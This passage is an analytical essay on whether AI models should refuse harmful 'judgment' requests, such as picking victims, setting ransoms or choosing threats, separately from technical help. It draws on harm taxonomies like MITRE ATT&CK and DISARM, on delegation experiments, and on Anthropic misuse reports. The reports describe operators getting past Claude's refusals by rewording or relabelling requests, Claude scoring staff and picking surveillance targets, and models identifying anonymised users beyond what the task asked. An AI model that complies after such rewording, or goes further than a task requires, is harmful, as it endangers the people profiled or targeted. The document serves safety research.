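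One exception in the 2025 Spec resembles the separation test. It let a model translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that the user had supplied, provided that the model added nothing new and did not refine dangerous details. OpenAI reasoned that the user already had the content, so changing its form added little risk. The exception didn't override the rule on illicit behaviour, so a blackmailer who had chosen the victim, the sum and every word of the threat couldn't rely on it to get the letter translated.

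The 2025 Spec also required agents to agree with the user on which sub-goals they could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when they had to stop for approval. This requirement addresses who makes a decision, but mainly to protect users from surprises. A criminal could agree to let an agent choose the victims, and only the rules against helping with crime would forbid it.

### What handing over a choice does to a person

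If delegating makes people more willing to do wrong, models have another reason to refuse to decide for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports a series of experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, that tested whether delegating has this effect. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

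Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, which they controlled by writing an explicit rule for each result, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Roughly three-quarters of those who wrote explicit rules were honest, compared with only 12 to 16% of those who used the dial. Dishonesty increased whether participants had to delegate or chose to.

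Explicit rules and the dial correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of request. Someone who writes a rule has to specify the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, and the machine only carries it out. Turning the dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out which lies to tell. The large difference in cheating between the two suggests that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out how.

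Those participants were no less to blame, provided they understood what the dial did. The experiments measured how people behaved, not how much they were to blame. But the results suggest that a model could prevent some wrongdoing by refusing to make a harmful choice for people, because some would be unwilling to state it themselves.

The effect is probably weaker in professional criminals. The participants were ordinary people who could gain small sums by misreporting a die roll, which is much less serious than threatening a hospital. The hackers in Anthropic's cases mostly chose their own targets, so naming a victim evidently didn't trouble them. The effect seems more relevant to an employee or official who would hesitate to list ten people for the police to question but would accept a system's list.

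Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions for human and AI agents. The human agents mostly refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, while the language models mostly complied. A person who delegates a choice to a model instead of a human may therefore be less likely to meet an objection. Developers can restore some of that resistance by training models to refuse, but the training would need to cover explicit instructions as well as vague goals.

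### Whether a refusal only keeps the model's hands clean

A model that writes ransomware but declines to name a victim might seem to be protecting only its own innocence, because the criminal can name a hospital in a few seconds and the ransomware works just as well.

Once the criminal has revealed the plan, this objection to combining help with refusal is right. It even understates the problem, because under Lepora and Goodin's account, knowingly writing the ransomware is enough to make the model complicit. The added-safeguard reading avoids the objection because the model refuses both requests. If the model wrote an innocent-looking script before learning of the extortion, it should also stop the technical help once the criminal mentions it.

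The trade-off reading has a better reply when a request for code doesn't reveal a crime. The good that an act does can outweigh the blame for complicity. Lepora and Goodin apply their framework to aid organisations in refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, and to doctors who treat people undergoing torture. Both groups may contribute to a wrong while helping its victims. A developer could similarly argue that giving exploit code to security testers protects enough people to justify some help to attackers. The developer has no comparable reason for telling an extortionist whom to threaten. The argument justifies making code widely available to people whose purpose is unknown, but it would not excuse writing code for someone who has announced an attack.

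A refusal may also protect people. It could make a mass attack unprofitable if the criminal needs a model to tailor thousands of demands. The die-roll experiments suggest it could also deter someone who doesn't want to make the choice personally. In those cases, the objection fails because the refusal does more than preserve innocence.

Even when refusing would not prevent harm, there can be a reason not to take part. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to refuse users who revealed an illicit purpose, even if the same information would be fine in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse the act. Anyone can look up the formula for the volume of a sphere, so refusing to calculate the size of a bomb does little to stop the bomber. The Spec also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, so the concern to avoid involvement can include a concern to protect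 the company. That is a poor reason to refuse to help a hospital's negotiator, but refusing a declared extortionist denies them nothing they were entitled to.

The hardest cases are those where answering would reduce the harm. *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)* (Soyo_Kim, 2025) reproduces the opening of Lepora and Goodin's book, in which a soldier asks a medical aid worker whether he should use condoms when committing rape. The aid worker says yes, because the victims would at least be spared infection or an unwanted pregnancy, but is unsure whether that is the right answer.

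A model faces a similar problem when a criminal asks it whether to attack a hospital or a law firm. Naming the law firm might save patients' lives, but it would make the firm a victim of the model's choice. A strict rule against making such judgments forbids that answer, while a rule based only on the amount of harm might require it. The model could instead warn that attacking the hospital might kill patients and urge the criminal to attack neither. The criminal might still attack the law firm, but the model would have tried to protect the patients without choosing another victim.

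## How lists of harms classify decisions

A developer that wanted models to treat judgments separately from technical work would have to name those judgments in the lists of harms it uses to build safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, generates training examples for its classifiers from a written list of permitted and harmful content. An entry for ransomware will produce plenty of requests for ransomware, but it may never produce a request to estimate what a hospital would pay, leaving the classifier no example of one to learn from.

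Safety tests depend on lists of harms in the same way. In 2024, MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, released a trial version of a safety test. To judge models' answers, it adapted Meta's classifier Llama Guard to the test's own list of hazards, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). The list therefore determined both what the test asked and what counted as a bad answer. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) lists 13 categories of hazard, but the test covered only seven of them.

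A model may still refuse a request that isn't on any list, because refusal training on similar requests can carry over to it. A broad entry such as "nonviolent crimes" also covers requests to choose whom to rob. But unless someone separates those requests from the rest, nobody knows how often the model refuses them.

### Subject, technique and role

Lists of harms can sort the same request in different ways. A list can group requests by the kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons, or by the technique, such as phishing or encrypting files. It can also group them by the part the answer plays in an operation, such as setting goals, choosing victims, building tools or carrying out the attack.

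The criminal who has broken into ten companies might ask which would pay the most and also ask for a script to copy their files. A subject list counts both requests as extortion if the purpose is clear. A technique list has an obvious place for the script but probably none for the ranking, because ranking companies isn't a way of attacking a computer. Of these lists, only a role list would separate the two requests on the grounds that one asks for a decision.

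*AILuminate*, the finished version of the MLCommons test, sorts hazards by subject into 12 categories. Five cover violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven cover hate, defamation, privacy, sexual content, self-harm and suicide, intellectual property infringement, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or law.

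MLCommons has written more than 24,000 prompts per language for the test and keeps half of them private for official testing. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, a set of specialised models classifies answers by whether they break the test's guidelines.

None of the 12 categories is specifically for choosing victims, pricing stolen data or designing threats. The test still covers those requests, since extortion is a nonviolent crime and blackmail often involves private information. But if one model writes malware and refuses to set ransoms, while another does the reverse, the two could get the same score for nonviolent crimes on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. That score wouldn't help anyone decide whether models need a separate rule for judgments.

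MLCommons could fix this without adding a thirteenth category by marking each existing prompt as a judgment request or a technical request and reporting both scores within each subject. Finding that very few of the prompts are judgment requests would also be useful.

### What ATT&CK records

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Anthropic used to study its 832 banned accounts, sorts attackers' behaviour by technique. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed it for exercises on a closely monitored part of its own network, where one team imitated real attackers and another tried to detect them. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK®* (2018) that the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected behaviour documented in real attacks. MITRE published the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques.

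The catalogue has two main levels. A tactic is an attacker's short-term goal, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, getting passwords is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is a technique. Strom and colleagues call the tactic the "why" of a technique, but it covers only the immediate reason, such as why an attacker copied the passwords, and not why the attacker chose a hospital's network over a law firm's.

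Each entry must include the data that could reveal the technique, advice on detecting it and ways to prevent it, although the editors may record that detection or prevention isn't possible. This format suits actions that leave traces on a victim's machines, but a criminal's decision to demand $500,000 leaves none until the demand arrives.

The catalogue has expanded as attackers' goals have changed. For its first few years it mostly described how attackers steal information, and it had no tactic for destroying data or shutting systems down. MITRE added one, called Impact, in 2019, after targeted ransomware and data-wiping attacks had become more common. Since 2023 it has listed the technique Financial Theft, which includes extortion. An analyst can therefore record that GTG-2002 extorted its victims, but the entry is the same whether the criminal or Claude worked out how much to demand.

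### The list that MITRE retired

MITRE once had a catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, that named some of these decisions. Published in 2017, it covered what attackers do before they enter a network. Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK® Framework Tactics* defines PRE-ATT&CK's 15 tactics. In Priority Definition Planning, an attacker identifies the main topics and questions to investigate. In Priority Definition Direction, the attacker collects and assigns the requirements for answering them. In Target Selection, the attacker narrows strategic goals down to a specific target. The other 12 tactics deal with gathering information, finding weaknesses, hiding the attacker's identity and preparing tools, infrastructure and false personas.

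PRE-ATT&CK described planning in the language of a state intelligence service. In one entry preserved in MITRE's *Pre Attack*, analysts receive requirements from their leaders and separate what the leaders need from what they want. A ransomware gang plans more loosely than that. PRE-ATT&CK covered target selection well but covered valuation and pressure tactics much less, and none of its 15 tactics was for setting a ransom or choosing a threat.

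MITRE folded PRE-ATT&CK into the main catalogue on 27 October 2020 as two new tactics. Reconnaissance covers gathering information for a future attack, and Resource Development covers making, buying or stealing what the attack will need. CyCognito's *MITRE ATT&CK* counts 148 techniques in the old catalogue and 16 in the two new tactics. These counts exaggerate the cut, because MITRE had begun dividing techniques into sub-techniques that July, and the new tactics had 57 of those. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2018), the main catalogue had also covered the old techniques for launching an attack and compromising a victim since 2018.

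A few months before the merger, Jen Burns, a cybersecurity engineer at MITRE, said on a Tripwire podcast that MITRE would keep only techniques that were technical, visible to some defenders, and demonstrably used by attackers. CyCognito, which sells security software, gives a practical reason for the merger: security teams had too little insight into what attackers did before a break-in, and the separate catalogue made it harder to connect that activity with defences against the later stages.

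Choosing a victim easily passes the test of use, since every targeted attack involves it, but visibility is a bigger problem. MITRE had marked several entries on setting priorities as undetectable by common defences, noting that only a few agencies and companies might have any insight into them. But it had also marked the development of remote-access malware as undetectable, because attackers do that work on their own machines, and the new catalogue still includes building malware. In Anthropic's study, 574 of the 832 accounts used a model for the Develop Capabilities technique, which includes building malware. Poor visibility therefore can't fully explain why decisions were excluded. The requirement that a technique be technical probably did more to exclude them.

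MITRE's new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, cover the information an attacker uses to choose a victim, but not the choice itself. An analyst can record that someone looked up ten companies' finances, but not that they then chose the third. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* now has 12 techniques for Reconnaissance and nine for Resource Development, and describes them as often preparing "to support targeting". MITRE's own notice is less clear about what changed. *Priority Definition Direction*, the page for one of the retired tactics, refers readers to the new tactics and describes the old content as merged into the main catalogue.

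Leaving out Target Selection was reasonable for MITRE's readers in 2020, who defended networks and had little use for a tactic they couldn't observe or block. An AI developer has a use for the category that most of those readers didn't, because it can read the conversation when a criminal asks its hosted model which company to extort. The choice of target, which the victim's security team couldn't see, is visible to the developer if the criminal states it.

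### How every observation fitted

Anthropic's study of the banned accounts found the gap six years later. All 13,873 observations matched a technique in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK had no entry for several behaviors that distinguished the most dangerous attackers. These included an AI linking the stages of an attack by itself, deciding in real time where to go next, and the "autonomous selection of targets".

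Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, which made a perfect match likely. Someone who used Claude solely to decide which companies to extort might have had no technique to match, and so might have been left out of the study. The 13,873 observations show that ATT&CK has names for the techniques attackers use, but they can't show how much activity falls outside the catalogue.

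A count of techniques leaves out whether a person or a model decides on their order. The espionage group GTG-1002, for example, used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The missing categories also affect the study's conclusion about decisions. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use models for "real-time, adaptive decision-making" inside a network than for preparation. Their main evidence is that only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used a model for lateral movement between compromised machines. This is an indirect measure, because it includes cases where a person chose the next machine and the model only wrote the command. It also leaves out cases where a model might decide which files are worth stealing without moving to another machine. The conclusion may well be right, but confirming it would require a record of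 whether the person or the model made each choice.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK that span the existing tactics and capture "agentic, autonomous, and decision-making behaviors". Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE and, in the meantime, is developing its own signals for patterns that don't fit ATT&CK, such as long sequences of unsupervised actions. Their study used version 18 of ATT&CK, and MITRE has since released version 19.

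The proposed categories would still miss many judgments because most of the categories concern autonomy. A category called "autonomous selection of targets" would leave out a chatbot that tells a criminal to extort a particular law firm, since a person asked the question and will act on the answer. To cover such cases, MITRE would need to record who made a choice separately from how much the model did unsupervised.

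Analysts could record who made a decision by adding a note to the existing entries. An analyst who recorded Financial Theft could also note whether a person set the sum, a model proposed it and a person accepted it, or the model set it alone. In many cases the analyst would have to write "unknown", as with the sums in GTG-2002.

Adding entries has drawbacks. In TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK*, a 2020 article, MITRE's Adam Pennington says that organisations that try to assess themselves against all 156 of the catalogue's main behaviours at once become overwhelmed. Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Attackers run a standard command to see how a computer connects to its network, but so do administrators fixing a fault, so a security team should usually log the command without raising an alarm. Developers should show the same restraint with ransom estimates.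 They could label every request for one, to learn who asks and why, and refuse only those whose context reveals a crime.

### DISARM and the usage policies

DISARM, a catalogue of the methods used in influence operations, does name decisions. These operations try to sway public opinion through deception. Volunteers began work on the catalogue in 2017 and modelled it on ATT&CK. It divides an operation into four phases (plan, prepare, execute and assess), according to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*.

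DISARM Foundation's *P01* defines the three tactics of the planning phase. Plan Strategy means defining the situation the operation is supposed to bring about. Plan Objectives means setting measurable goals that lead to that situation. Target Audience Analysis means studying people's locations, politics, finances and other attributes to tailor the operation's messages, and finding differences that could divide opposing groups. Techniques within these tactics can also be decisions. For example, *Determine Strategic Ends* (2023) consists of deciding what long-term advantage a campaign is meant to win.

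The definition of Plan Objectives nearly separates judgment from technical work. Under it, an objective should not specify "the way and means of accomplishment", so the person who sets it chooses a goal and leaves the execution to others. The audience analysis includes judgments about how to pressure people, since deciding which grievance will split a group is much like deciding which threat will frighten a victim.

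DISARM can include decisions because its rule for admitting techniques differs from MITRE's. MITRE wants evidence that attackers have used a technique, while DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* describes a catalogue built from both historical and hypothetical methods. Analysts can therefore list a planning stage without having watched anyone plan, but they often have to infer the planning from its results. Someone who sees 50 similar posts can be fairly sure that a campaign produced them in bulk, but can only guess at the strategy behind them.

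The DISARM Foundation reports that the European Commission and some governments, including France's, use the catalogue to tag their reports on influence operations. Those tags describe the operation as a whole. In the Kenyan political campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the operator chose the messages and Claude turned them into posts. An analyst could correctly tag the campaign with Plan Objectives whether the operator or Claude had chosen the messages. A tag useful for safeguards would have to describe what the user asked the model to do.

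Even then, it would apply to many harmless requests, because a category can separate decisions from execution without separating harmful decisions from harmless ones. Advertisers, charities and health officials all study their audiences. The World Health Organization has used DISARM in its work against anti-vaccination campaigns in Europe, and anyone countering such a campaign needs to know whom it targets.

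AI companies' usage policies prohibit some judgments about people. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited scoring or rating individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, including through profiling and social scoring. It also prohibited predicting from a profile alone whether someone would commit a crime. These rules apply to the judgment whether or not the user also asks for code. The Chinese user who got guidance assigning ten citizens to categories of police control would have had trouble describing that work in a way that fell outside these rules.

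The same rules don't cover most judgments in extortion, such as ranking ten companies by ability to pay or estimating what a stolen database is worth, because these aren't ratings of individuals. OpenAI's policy covered those judgments through general prohibitions on threats, intimidation, illicit activities and breaking into other people's systems. Planning a violent attack likewise came under its prohibition on terrorism and violence. These prohibitions are defined by subject, so they forbid both help with choosing a victim and help with writing malware, without distinguishing the two.

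These lists probably name the judgment in surveillance but not in extortion because their rules draw on different areas of law. Laws on privacy and discrimination have long treated scoring people as a harm in itself, even when the score is accurate and no break-in is involved. Criminal law treats choosing a victim as part of the crime that follows. Such a list may be enough to govern users, because extortion is forbidden anyway. It is less useful as a source of training examples, because someone has to decide how many of the extortion requests should ask for code and how many for decisions.

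### Two cases under three kinds of list

The table classifies the GTG-2002 extortion and the Iranian unit's search for government critics, in which Claude picked out 39 accounts from a large set of tweets. It classifies the subject of each case by AILuminate's categories, the method by ATT&CK's techniques, and the decisions as target selection, valuation or pressure tactics.

| Sorted by | Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Search for government critics | What the label leaves out |
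|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nonviolent crimes; privacy | Privacy, if public posts count | Whether the model wrote code or made decisions |
| Technique | Scanning, stealing credentials, disguising malware, extracting data, extortion | Little beyond gathering information | Who chose the data, the sums or the 39 accounts |
| Decision | Valuation (which data to take, how much to demand); pressure tactics (which threats to make) | Target selection (which accounts to single out) | The break-ins and malware; the work of processing the tweets |

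The technique labels describe the extortion much better than the surveillance. GTG-2002 broke into networks, which ATT&CK covers, so an analyst would miss the ransom calculations but still see a serious attack. The Iranian unit could do its work by reading public posts. An analyst using ATT&CK might record only that someone collected information about people, a description that also fits market research. ATT&CK has no entry for the harmful part of Claude's answer, which was the choice of 39 accounts.

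Subject labels have a different problem with surveillance. The AI Alliance notes that AILuminate's list focuses on activities that are usually illegal. That focus covers extortion, which is a crime nearly everywhere, but a government can legalize monitoring its own critics. Whether the search for the 39 accounts counts as a privacy violation may then depend on whose law the test writer has in mind.

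The decision labels describe the surveillance best, but they would cover little of Lakana 360, the interception system in Mali, because Claude's work on it was mainly engineering. A developer that replaced its technical categories with decision categories would start to catch the 39 accounts but miss most of the work on Lakana 360. Classifiers can give a request more than one label, so the developer could add decision labels and keep the technical ones.

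## Which requests trained models refuse, judgments or code

A separate rule for harmful judgment requests would change little if models already refused most of them. Safety tests built on lists of subjects can't show whether models do. Anthropic's accounts of users it has banned are more useful, because some record both what Claude refused and what it supplied.

### Four operations with recorded refusals

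The contrast between refusing judgments and writing code is sharpest in GTG-34007, the Iranian case in which Claude picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Two linked units, which Anthropic associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, operated 16 Claude accounts between them. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but many requests for surveillance software got past the safeguards. Claude helped one unit with a tool for matching phone numbers to identities, a page for phishing national ID numbers, and a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while it collected people's identities from social networks.

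That case alone suggests that the model refuses judgments and writes code. Profiling people for a security agency includes deciding who counts as an opponent, while a browser extension collects whatever its programmer specified. Claude refused to write a profile when asked directly, but it helped the other unit build the front end of a shared case-management system that stored profiles. Each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social accounts, and had a tab for "action".

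However, Claude also made a judgment for the unit with the front end, because its network analysis of tweets picked out the 39 accounts. Anthropic doesn't quote the requests, so it is unclear why Claude refused to profile people but agreed to single them out. The wording may have mattered, because the harm is explicit in a request to profile a dissident, while a request to analyse a network sounds like research. Claude didn't always refuse to write propaganda either. A separate user at the same location as one of the units set it up to write propaganda in the voices of three Iranian writers.

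In GTG-14010, the Chinese effort to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria, Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale. It still profiled people who might be vulnerable to recruitment. The operator especially looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

Anthropic describes the declined requests as among the most severe. The interrogation request may fit that description, but a profile showing whose family is within reach could do as much damage as a list of interrogation questions. Both requests concern how to put pressure on a person, so the difference between judgments and code can't explain why Claude refused one and answered the other.

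GTG-14021 covers three linked operations by Chinese police and state security bodies. In one, a user asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user tried a different prompt, it produced guidance that assigned ten private citizens to categories of "control". In another operation, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

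The request that Anthropic considers the most serious of the group was for facts rather than a judgment. A state security bureau wanted details of places where activists would gather abroad, including the start, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau had already chosen the march, so Claude only had to find this information. Training a model to be careful only about choosing targets would give it no special reason to refuse this request.

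In GTG-04001, the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories attributed to anonymous sources. But Claude kept scoring the operation's staff and recommending whom to dismiss after the operator relabelled the political criteria in neutral terms. Claude may have treated the two requests differently because someone named as a militant could be killed, whereas a staff member with a low score would lose a job. The neutral wording could also explain the difference, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

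Claude refused at least one judgment and supplied at least one in each of these four operations. Only GTG-34007 shows it refusing judgments while providing code, and even there it made a judgment by choosing the 39 accounts.

### Openly harmful requests

Claude also refuses code when the request is plainly malicious. GTG-30006 was an Iranian who built malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and hid its purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

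These cases suggest another explanation for the pattern in GTG-34007. Claude may refuse requests that reveal a harmful purpose, whether for judgments or code, and judgment requests may reveal it more often. Someone can request a browser extension without saying who will use it or against whom, but anyone requesting a profile of a dissident has to identify the dissident.

In Yuan and colleagues' fireworks example, o3 received two requests for the same information and refused only the one with more sinister wording. This shows that wording alone can affect whether a model refuses, although the example involved just one question and one model.

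A similar case in Malaysia involved many judgments. GTG-84005, which Anthropic links to a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. The platform profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and was designed to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. Claude recognised one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and balked at language that openly described a psychological operation. GTG-84005 then negotiated cleaner wording and kept building towards the same capability.

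But models don't always refuse openly worded requests. GTG-30005, an Iran-linked user, had Claude collect public data and develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. This material included a list of American personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. Anthropic mentions no refusals in its account of the case. Claude may have refused some requests, but it complied with at least some, since it produced the recommendations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) also specifically noted that governments had used Claude to select surveillance targets.

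Claude sometimes recognises a problem without refusing. In one Russian state-media operation, it flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. While scoring staff in GTG-04001, it warned about political weighting and then continued scoring. A researcher who counted only refusals would record both cases as ordinary compliance, but counting the warnings as successes would ignore that the users got what they wanted.

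### Why the cases can't give refusal rates

Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which are generally ones where the user achieved something. Someone who asked Claude to choose a kidnapping victim and gave up after repeated refusals would probably not appear. The selection therefore makes Claude's refusals look less effective than they are.

Selection can also bias the report toward operations in which Claude refused something. Anthropic opened one of its biology investigations after a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. If blocked requests help investigators find suspicious users, operations without any refusals are harder to find and may be missing from the report.

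Few of the accounts include numbers. "Nine out of ten" applies to one user's openly malicious requests, and there is no comparable figure for the profiling requests in GTG-34007. The "many" software requests that passed could be nearly all of them or only a small share. The cases also involve several versions of Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which may not refuse at the same rates.

Users also change what they ask for. Suppose an Iranian operator asks for ten profiles and ten programs on the first day, and Claude refuses half of each. If the operator finds another way to get profiles but not programs, they will stop asking for profiles and keep rewording their requests for programs. After a month, the logs will contain many more successful requests for programs than for profiles, even though Claude refused both at the same rate at first.

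### Refusals in tests of current models

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the requests. Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate headings for tests of single harmful requests, longer conversations, malicious use of the company's coding agent, malicious use of agents that operate a computer, and influence campaigns. None of these headings separates decisions from technical work.

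Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests in chat somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but as an agent it refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as they did. Refusals in chat can get worse while refusals as an agent stay the same, so chat refusals are a poor guide to how an agent will behave. These results only compare Mythos 5.1 with earlier models, so they don't show whether it refuses more in chat or as an agent.

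Anthropic ran its standard harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of the safeguards around Fable 5.1, so the results mostly reflect the model's own training. But standing safety instructions on Claude's consumer website also improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic found the same for Opus 5 when it compared the website with direct developer access, which had no such instructions. A criminal who builds software on Claude may therefore meet fewer refusals than one who asks the same question on the website.

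An automated audit found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation it could not check. This weakness affects both judgments and code, because a criminal can use a false claim to get an exploit or to explain why they want to know which of a company's executives would be easiest to deceive.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. A test that contained only malicious requests would have missed the increase in mistaken refusals. Sonnet 5 was also more likely to raise concerns early in a conversation, for instance by asking what something was for before starting to make it. That question is most useful for code, because a request for a script often gives no purpose,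 while a request to choose which of ten extortion victims to threaten makes its purpose clear.

The tests of influence campaigns come closer to combining judgment and technical work, since a campaign requires choosing an audience and a message as well as writing software to run the accounts. Anthropic reported a score for a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, but that score measures what the model can do, not what it would refuse. Even if a model refused a whole campaign, the refusal wouldn't show which part caused it, or whether the model would have written the software for someone who had already chosen the audience.

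Some of the highest published refusal rates reflect the subject of the questions rather than the user's purpose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5 in June 2026. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions, went to the less restricted Opus 4.8. These were ordinary benchmark questions, but their subject triggered the safeguards. Anthropic still describes Fable 5.2's strong safeguards by field, and a high refusal rate in those fields doesn't show whether the model would refuse a question such as which hospital would pay most.

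Comparing refusal rates for text and code also wouldn't show whether models refuse judgments more often than technical work. Code can contain a judgment, such as a formula that ranks people for arrest, and text can give technical help, such as an explanation of how to get past a firewall. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests for text and 60% of those for code, the gap could come from how the test writer divided judgments and technical work between the two formats.

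AgentHarm, a 2024 test of whether agents would carry out malicious tasks, included harmless counterparts to its harmful tasks. These are worth keeping because they help distinguish a model that refuses from one that can't do the work. AgentHarm tested models that are now long out of date, and it sorted its tasks by subjects such as fraud and harassment.

### Ability without refusal

The distinction between refusing and being unable to help matters because models aren't equally good at judgments and code. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested both. The targeting test had 200 tasks, made from generated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort people into targets of interest, close associates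 who might be indirectly useful, and people who didn't matter to the investigation.

That sorting is close to target selection, although the researchers supplied the categories. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, and an analyst would need roughly two and a half hours just to read it. Claude Mythos Preview, which did best, completed its assessment in about 11 minutes.

In the weapons task, the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle using only a forward camera and basic motion and pressure sensors. They could revise the code after each flight. Across nine levels of difficulty, Opus 5's code hit the vehicle on 20% of 540 launches. Code from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, hit it on 1.6%. But Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 5 at sorting people.

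If Claude refused both tasks, a security agency with Kimi K3 could still sort protesters almost as well but would guide drones much worse. The comparison covers only one kind of judgment and one kind of engineering, and the posts were artificial, with some repetitive and unnatural phrasing. Kimi K3 also came much closer to the Claude models at dropping a payload on a stationary target. Still, the results count against assuming that hosted models have a special advantage in judgment that a refusal would take away.

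Anthropic measured ability in these tests, so the results don't include refusal rates. In a related test, models had to estimate where anonymised Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, and they regularly tried to identify the users in order to locate them. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post for somebody's grandmother and searched family records for it. This suggests that models can go further than a task requires. Nobody had asked for the person's name, so checking only the request would not have revealed this behaviour.

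### What safe-completion training would do with a judgment

Refusal rates become harder to interpret when a model can give a partial answer. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so the model learns more from how dangerous its answer is than from how alarming the request sounds. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way were safer on dual-use requests than refusal-trained models, their remaining failures were less severe, and they were more helpful.

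The method suits many technical requests because the answer itself contains the dangerous material. A model can explain how ransomware works in general and leave out the code. The explanation is still useful to a student, and someone who compares it with a version that includes the code can see what is missing.

A judgment can be a single name. Suppose a user admits to holding stolen data from ten companies and asks which one would pay the most. The answer "the law firm" contains no dangerous knowledge, but it could determine which company is threatened. A grader applying OpenAI's policy could decide either that a name doesn't materially lower the barrier to the crime, since the criminal could have picked a company unaided, or that the admission of extortion makes any choice unsafe.

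The table shows how much depends on that decision. All the scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety if the grader ignores the admission | Reward | Safety if the grader counts it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the company | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains in general what makes companies pay | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Declines and urges the user to stop | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

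If the grader ignores the admission, training pushes the model towards naming a victim. If the grader takes it into account, naming a victim scores zero, but the general explanation still beats the refusal by 0.30 to 0.20, so the model would learn to explain briefly to an admitted extortionist how to choose victims. The refusal would score higher only if the grader rated the explanation's safety below 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A developer that wants declared criminals to get no help with judgments therefore has to write that into the safety policy, since multiplying the scores won't automatically produce that result.

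Partial answers are more useful for valuation. A hospital's negotiator who wants to know what attackers might accept could do a lot with a broad range and some advice about how such negotiations usually go. The same range could help an extortionist, but less than a figure based on one hospital's accounts would. For pressure tactics, a model can similarly explain in general why victims pay without writing a threat aimed at a particular person. Target selection is harder to answer partially. A model can explain what makes companies vulnerable, but once it names one, it has little detail left to withhold.

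A model trained to refuse judgments separately from technical work could refuse fewer requests and still do less harm. Counting refusals would make it look worse than a model that refused half of all harmful requests and answered the rest in full. A fair comparison of judgments and code has to measure what the user could do with each answer.

### A matched-pair experiment

None of these tests keeps the intended harm the same and changes only whether the user asks for a judgment or for technical work. Researchers could do that with matched pairs of requests.

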